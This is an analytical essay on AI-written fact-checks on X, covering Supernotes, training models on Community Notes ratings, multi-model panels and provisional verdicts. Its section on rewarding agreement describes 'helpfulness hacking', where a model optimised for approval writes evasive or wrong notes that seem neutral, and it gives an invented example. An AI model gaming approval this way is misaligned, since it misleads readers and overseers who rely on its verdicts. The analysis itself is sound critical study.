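*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to fact-checks. When none of the proposed notes on a post has won enough support, the system merges them into one. The paper's example concerns Joe Biden's supposed promise to cancel medical debt if re-elected. One note said that a president lacks the authority, and another said that his administration planned to remove medical debt from credit reports. The merged note includes both facts and leaves out a third note's blunt "He's not going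 to do it."

GPT-4o-mini writes 100 candidate notes from different combinations of the notes. A second model, trained on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings, predicts how each member of a random jury of real raters would rate each candidate. Its only information about each rater is their leniency and rater factor. The software then calculates a note score from the predicted ratings, as X does from real ones. It discards candidates that are opinionated or too long, or that contain new links, and picks the highest-scoring one left.

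The researchers tested the merged notes on 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each participant compared the merged notes with the best existing notes on 12 posts, without knowing which was which.

| | Best existing note | Merged note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Chosen as the more helpful of the two | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Average note score | 0.24 | 0.32 |

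The 75.2% is probably higher than the system would achieve on typical posts, because De and colleagues included only posts for which the simulated jury had predicted that the merged note would beat the existing ones and score above X's threshold of 0.40.

The merged notes' actual scores averaged only 0.32. One likely reason is that each merged note received only about five ratings, and X's method pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. Another is that picking the best of up to 100 candidates favours those whose scores the simulated jury overestimated. On older posts, the jury identified the highest-scoring note 70% of the time, about twice as often as chance, but only 49% of the time when there were more than three notes to choose from.

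Merging also requires existing notes, and most posts that users ask Grok about have none. In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) found that a simpler version of the method worked on only 54% of their 488 political posts, even though each had a displayed note. Their own system lists what is missing or disputed in a post, then searches for those points. It produced notes for 99% of the posts, and evaluators preferred them to the displayed human-written notes in 69% of comparisons. But like the other systems in the test, it cited sources that leaned somewhat left of centre, which could reduce its support on the right.

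### Training a model on the crowd's ratings

Supernotes chooses among drafts without changing the model that writes them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose changing the model itself through "reinforcement learning from community feedback". Companies already train assistants by rewarding answers that a small group of paid workers prefers. Under this proposal, the reward would come from the predicted reactions of people across the political spectrum:

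1. The model writes a note.
2. A second model predicts how different types of raters would respond.
3. The software combines the predictions into an expected note score.
4. Training adjusts the first model so that it becomes more likely to write notes that score well.

The paper is a proposal and reports no results. Three of its nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, and the Community Writer now uses a Grok model trained in roughly this way. On a random 10% of posts, X also let the program submit a note from its other Grok model, which could provide a fair test of the custom training. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of writing techniques is limited.

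Adapting this to the @grok account would raise two further problems. The ratings apply to notes, so nobody knows whether a model trained on them would give better answers in conversation. X would also have a near-monopoly on the method, because its terms forbid outsiders from using its content to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind AI assistants. X would choose which ratings to use and how much each camp's approval counted, so this training wouldn't by itself prevent hidden control.

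### Does rewarding agreement reward evasion?

A model rewarded for approval may learn to please people instead of informing them. Li and colleagues, who support training on ratings, warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive notes that seem neutral but are wrong. They also expect such training to push models towards a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style.

Evidence suggests that raters would reward the wrong things. *Beyond the Crowd* (2026), a study of health notes, found that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. In Wack and Warren's data, notes saying that a post was accurate got slightly better ratings when Grok had judged the post false than when it had judged it true.

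An evasive answer can be true. Suppose an assistant is choosing between two replies to the Los Angeles rumour. The predicted ratings here are invented, and the score follows the simplified method used earlier, which subtracts a baseline of 0.3 from the average of the two camps' ratings.

| Reply | Left | Right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The county's log shows no batch without votes for Pratt. | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
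| Early totals can be incomplete while counting continues. | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The second reply wins, although it doesn't say whether the rumour is true. A check for false statements wouldn't catch this omission, because the reply contains none.

The usual answer to the objection is that sources and accuracy checks can constrain the model. In Singh and colleagues' system, the model that writes the note can't search the web. It must leave out any claim that an earlier search didn't support and can cite only links from that search. This makes invented sources less likely, but the model can still repeat a real source's mistake. Costello and colleagues' experiments offer some encouragement, since telling models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

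Automatic checks can introduce a bias of their own. In *CoVer*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a program that weighs conflicting evidence and tested it on posts where contributors had written opposing notes. The program matched the crowd's outcome 86.0% of the time, but the crowd had judged 81% of the posts in the dataset misleading, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have done almost as well.

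The program's balanced accuracy, which gives accurate and misleading posts equal weight, was only 64.5%. If the test posts had the same mix as the full dataset, the two figures imply that it recognised about 99% of the misleading posts but only about 30% of the accurate ones. This imbalance is partly deliberate, because the program treats insufficient evidence as grounds for "refuted". The crowd's ratings also served as the answer key, so the test can't show whether the program would catch a mistake that both camps shared.

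A safer arrangement would let the evidence determine the verdict and use predicted approval only to choose the wording. Software would first reject any draft that gave no verdict on the claim or whose sources didn't support its verdict. It would then pick the remaining draft that both camps were most likely to accept. This would rule out the second reply in the example. The assistant could still look for a less irritating way to describe the county's log, but it would give the verdict even if no version reached 0.40.

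This answers the objection only to the extent that the evidence check works. Li and colleagues suggest supporting the check with a debate in which one AI attacks a note's sources and reasoning and another defends them. Human raters then decide which AI is right. But debates take raters' time, and someone would still have to decide which sources count as reliable.

### Showing where several models disagree

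An assistant could also have models from several companies check the claim. Each model would run its own search without seeing the others' answers. Readers would see each model's verdict and sources, along with how many rated the claim true and how many rated it false. No single company could then secretly change the whole result.

Wack and Warren's recheck of Grok's verdicts gives an idea of how often a panel of two models would agree. If their sample is typical, Perplexity's model would agree with about 73% of Grok's true-or-false verdicts, contradict about 16%, and reach no clear verdict on the other 11%. A reader who now gets a confident answer from Grok would therefore see a warning about a quarter of the time.

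Agreement among the panel's models is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 85% of true-or-false claims right. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 75% of claims, and 97% of those shared verdicts are right. Now suppose each model is still right 85% of the time, but on 10% of claims both are wrong because they relied on the same bad source. They then agree on 91% of claims, but only 89% of the shared verdicts are right.

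Shared errors are most likely during breaking news. In the first hours of the Los Angeles rumour, models from different companies would all have been searching the web when it had few corrections. A panel also leaves the reader to settle any disagreement between models, and someone who dislikes the majority verdict can quote a model that gave a different one.

Agreement between models might still help with legitimacy. He and colleagues found that people tend to choose a chatbot that matches their politics, so a conservative might take a correction more seriously if Grok and a model with a left-leaning reputation both gave it. There seems to be no published test of this.

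### Provisional answers that a crowd can overturn

Another design would keep the assistant's speed but treat its first answer as provisional. It could work as follows:

1. The assistant answers immediately, links to its sources and labels the verdict provisional.
2. The answer also goes to Community Notes contributors, who rate it as they would a note.
3. If both camps approve the answer, the label changes to "confirmed". If they approve a note that contradicts it, the label changes to "overturned", and X notifies everyone who asked.
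4. If neither happens, the answer stays provisional. The label shows whether it has too few ratings or whether raters disagree.

The nearest existing system is X's Collaborative Notes, in which contributors help revise an AI draft. But the public sees a draft only if it reaches Helpful status, so readers get no provisional answer. Keith Coleman of X said the same process might later extend to other AI note writers, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

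In Los Angeles, this design would have given readers a link to the county's results while raters were deadlocked. But it would also have shown them Grok's early replies, which tended to support the rumour. DiResta expects that an AI agent may soon be able to ask an election official for confirmation while writing a fact-check. Until then, an early answer should say plainly that officials haven't yet explained the numbers.

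### What would happen to 1,000 questioned posts

The rates that Wack and Warren observed in early 2026 show how rarely the crowd would settle anything. This table applies them to 1,000 posts that users had asked Grok about:

| Time | Posts with a displayed note |
|---|---|
| Before the first question | 2 |
| Within an hour of it | 4 |
| Within a day | 27 |
| After at least seven months | 33 |

Answers on the other 967 posts would stay provisional. Many of those posts would lack a note or enough ratings, but some on bitterly disputed subjects would stay deadlocked no matter how many people rated them.

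About three of the 33 notes would reverse Grok's verdict. About 22 would be on posts that Grok had judged false, so they would generally support its verdict. Another five would be on posts it had judged true, but about two of those would object to something like the post's framing without disputing its main claim. The other six would be on posts for which Grok had given no true-or-false verdict, or for which the researchers had recovered no answer.

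Under X's current rules, notes calling a post accurate never appear, so the crowd also couldn't confirm any of the roughly 334 posts that Grok had judged true. A "true" verdict could only stay provisional or be overturned, and readers might reasonably conclude that the crowd doubted all of those posts.

### If the crowd could confirm true claims

Allowing confirming notes would still leave most answers provisional. Contributors had written at least one confirming note on about 53 of every 1,000 posts. Of the posts with a critical note, between 21% and 32% had one displayed. If confirming notes were displayed at the same rate, they would appear on about 11 to 17 of the 1,000 posts, raising the number with a displayed note from 33 to at most 50. Even if X displayed a confirming note on all 53, at least 914 answers would remain provisional.

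Some of these notes would contradict Grok, since contributors wrote confirming notes on 6.6% of the posts it had judged false and 5.0% of those it had judged true. X would need to test such notes before letting them overturn a verdict. But the change would at least let the crowd support a "true" verdict as well as a "false" one.

A shortage of raters would limit any version of this design. Collecting the usual minimum of ten ratings for every post in the largest feed for AI note writers would take about 244,000 ratings a day. Contributors gave about 160,000 a day to notes written in the first nine months of 2026.

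Reusing approved answers would save some of that work. Li and colleagues propose matching notes that people have already approved to new posts making the same claim. One approved answer could have covered all 29 of the Los Angeles posts that DiResta found. But a note could be attached to the wrong post, such as a note about an old video to a new one that looks similar, so they suggest letting users vote against the match separately from the note.

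Hundreds of the assistant's answers will never be settled, but X could still measure its overall reliability. Each month, X could take a random sample of 400 answers, 200 about claims that favour each party, and have a jury of 30 people from both camps judge each one. If about 15% of verdicts were wrong, the sample could reveal a gap of roughly seven percentage points between the error rates for the two parties. Jurors would make 12,000 judgments a month, less than a tenth of the ratings that contributors now give in a day, though checking the evidence properly would take longer than rating a note.
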